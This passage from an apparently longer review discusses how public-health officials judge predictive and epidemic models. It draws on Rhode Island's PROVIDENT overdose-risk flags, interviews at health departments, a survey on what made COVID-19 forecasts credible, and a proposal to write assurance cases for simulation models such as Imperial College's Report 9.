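The PROVIDENT project in Rhode Island validated its predictions by place. Its model flags the 20% of neighborhoods it rates at highest risk of overdose deaths over the next six months, and in testing, more than 40% of the deaths occurred in those neighborhoods. An official could repeat that figure to a city council. It also makes the model's limits fairly clear, because up to 60% of deaths occurred in neighborhoods the model didn't flag. The official should still ask how many deaths a simple list of last year's worst neighborhoods would have captured.

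Skinner, Neill and colleagues, in *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, studied whether the flags affected which neighborhoods users looked at. The users were 36 staff members of three community organizations that serve people who use drugs. They were not officials, but they faced a similar decision about where to send help. The project randomly assigned Rhode Island's 39 cities and towns to have their flags shown or hidden. The table gives the share of flagged neighborhoods that at least one user clicked on. The ratios are adjusted for earlier flags and clicks, recent overdoses and demographics.

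| Period | Flag shown | Flag hidden | Adjusted ratio (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2022 | 92% | 52% | 1.67 (1.31 to 2.14) |
| June to November 2022 | 29% | 10% | 2.20 (1.00 to 4.86) |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 61% | 43% | 1.29 (0.93 to 1.78) |
| July to December 2023 | 54% | 23% | 2.41 (1.50 to 3.86) |
| December 2023 to July 2024 | 32% | 33% | 0.97 (0.67 to 1.42) |

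The flags drew attention in most periods, though the difference in the third period could be due to chance and there was no difference in the last. Clicking on a neighborhood showed its past flags, demographics and busiest places, but no feature attributions. People were therefore willing to look at places a model had flagged without being shown why. Cross-hatching marked the towns without predictions, and may itself have discouraged people from clicking on them.

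A click is weak evidence of appropriate reliance. Skinner and colleagues did not measure whether organizations moved supplies or staff to flagged neighborhoods, or whether doing so was the right decision. The model also had to flag at least one neighborhood in every town, so some flags marked the riskiest part of a fairly safe town.

The users were unusually well prepared. Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, describe workshops that began with about ten hours of training in subjects such as rates, percentages and reading maps. The project paid the organizations for attending. Even so, staff in all three focus groups said they were short-staffed and covered several roles, so lack of time may explain some of the low use better than lack of trust.

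### Health departments after COVID-19

*Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2025) reports interviews with 23 staff members of three state and six local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Some distrusted models because they were unfamiliar, because there were so many of them, or because forecasts during the pandemic had been inaccurate or inconsistent. One state informatics specialist thought policymakers did not trust forecasts much and "shouldn't trust them that much," because COVID-19 forecasts were still not very good. On this view, a campaign to build confidence in models would not address the problem, which was their accuracy.

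The researchers recommend local validation, but the participants' complaints show how hard this is for a small county. Developers often combine several counties to get enough cases, but the result no longer describes any one of them. If they use only one county, the numbers are too small to trust. Privacy rules can also prevent a department from sharing counts below 11.

If a county should expect five cases a week, a forecast of five will still be off by two or more about half the time by chance. If the true rate is seven and the model keeps predicting five, officials would need about 11 weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the error, and the outbreak could be over by then. A county with ten times as many cases would need about a week. A rural department may therefore have to rely on tests of the model in similar counties, as a small hospital does with a sepsis model.

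Participants also wanted models to include only measures they could take. For example, a department that isn't allowed to require masks can't use even an accurate forecast of what they would achieve.

### What officials make of a track record

A published record of past forecasts is the closest thing to a validation statement for an epidemic model. In *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) asked people who had taken part in COVID-19 policy discussions what had given them confidence in forecasts. The survey enrolled 143 people from 46 countries, and the answers to this question cover 85 of them. The table shows the factors that were among the leading ones in at least two income groups. A dash means that the factor was not a leading one for that group.

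| Source of confidence | High income (25 people) | Upper-middle (12) | Lower-middle (35) | Low income (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modelers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Talking directly with the modelers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
| A clear statement of uncertainty | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |
| Track record of earlier forecasts | – | – | 60% | 38% |
| Transparent assumptions | 68% | – | – | 38% |

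Knowing the modelers' earlier work ranked first in three of the four groups. This could mean that people had checked whether earlier forecasts came true, or that they knew a team's reputation. Christen and colleagues conclude from this and 11 interviews that credibility depended more on relationships and local relevance than on statistical sophistication. They recruited largely through professional networks, so their sample probably overrepresents people who already knew modelers.

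Relationships may matter more where people can't judge the methods themselves. Thirteen of 50 respondents from lower-middle-income countries said they had not understood the modeling methods, compared with one of 33 from high-income countries. Some interviewees said colleagues resisted models from abroad, which they saw as out of touch with local data and imposed without consultation. A model's good record elsewhere would not necessarily have persuaded them, and it shouldn't be enough on its own, for the reasons Van Calster and colleagues give.

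The survey covered what made people confident but did not test whether their confidence was justified. To test that, researchers would have to give officials the track records of a good and a bad model and see whether they relied more on the good one. They should also record the officials' own forecasts, because a model that outperforms other models may still add little to what its users already expect. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), public-health officials predicted two features of a disease season about as well as a traditional computational model did.

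Many epidemic models can't have a track record. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 536 COVID-19 studies that used agent-based models, which simulate individual people infecting one another. Only nine made real-time forecasts, while 294 explored behavior or policies, such as what would happen if schools closed. Nobody can check the prediction for a policy that no government adopted. Two-thirds of the studies claimed to be relevant to policy, but only 12 described a comprehensive framework for validation.

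Acting on a forecast can also make its accuracy harder to judge. During Britain's 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a model predicted a much larger epidemic than occurred, and the government had millions of animals killed. Von Hoene and colleagues attribute the error to an assumption that the disease could pass between neighboring farms. But a smaller outbreak than predicted after a cull doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, so someone has to examine the model's assumptions.

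### Putting the case for a model in writing

Some researchers try to make a model's results easier to use without re-examining whether they are right. Stival, Schiavon and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Complex Statistical Models to a Public Health Audience*, built a web app for a model of chronic disease in Italy. The model's original results were odds ratios for 107 local health units. Odds ratios are hard to read and describe differences between individuals, so the app instead estimates how many people in an area have a disease. This avoids a problem like the one in Pennsylvania, because the number of sick people can rise as the population ages even when each generation is healthier than the last. However, Stival and colleagues treat the model as already validated, so a policymaker who finds the app clear still needs other reasons to believe its estimates.

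Habli, Sujan and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models*, propose giving policymakers those reasons in a form that engineers use for railways and nuclear plants. An assurance case has a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains how far the evidence supports the claim and what assumptions this requires. For the Pennsylvania map, the claim might be that sending overdose-reversal drugs to the highest-scoring ZIP codes will reach the people most at risk. The evidence would be the AUROC of 0.861. The argument would have to assume that people without prescriptions are at risk in the same places as people with them. Once someone has written down that assumption, an official can dispute it without knowing any statistics.

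Their example is Report 9, the Imperial College London simulation that influenced Britain's response to COVID-19 in March 2020. They separate the scientific claim, about how a set of restrictions would affect infections and hospitals, from the policy claim that the government should adopt them. The policy claim needs its own argument, covering matters the simulation left out, such as economic damage and delayed cancer treatment. Scientists would be responsible for the scientific claim and politicians for the policy claim.

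The simulation itself is also open to doubt. The Imperial team had adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza, and its lead author said the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". The report also assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care with invasive ventilation. This was much too high, partly because "critical care" includes gentler treatments in many other countries. The report listed this assumption, so a hospital doctor could have challenged it, whereas a heat map or a list of important variables would have been little help in finding it.

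Habli and colleagues did not test whether officials make better decisions with an assurance case. The modelers would usually write the case themselves, and a well-written argument can persuade people of a wrong conclusion, as written explanations did in the experiments with medical students. Preparing the case would also take time, which is scarce at the start of an epidemic, so departments would probably need to agree on the format and the reviewers in advance.
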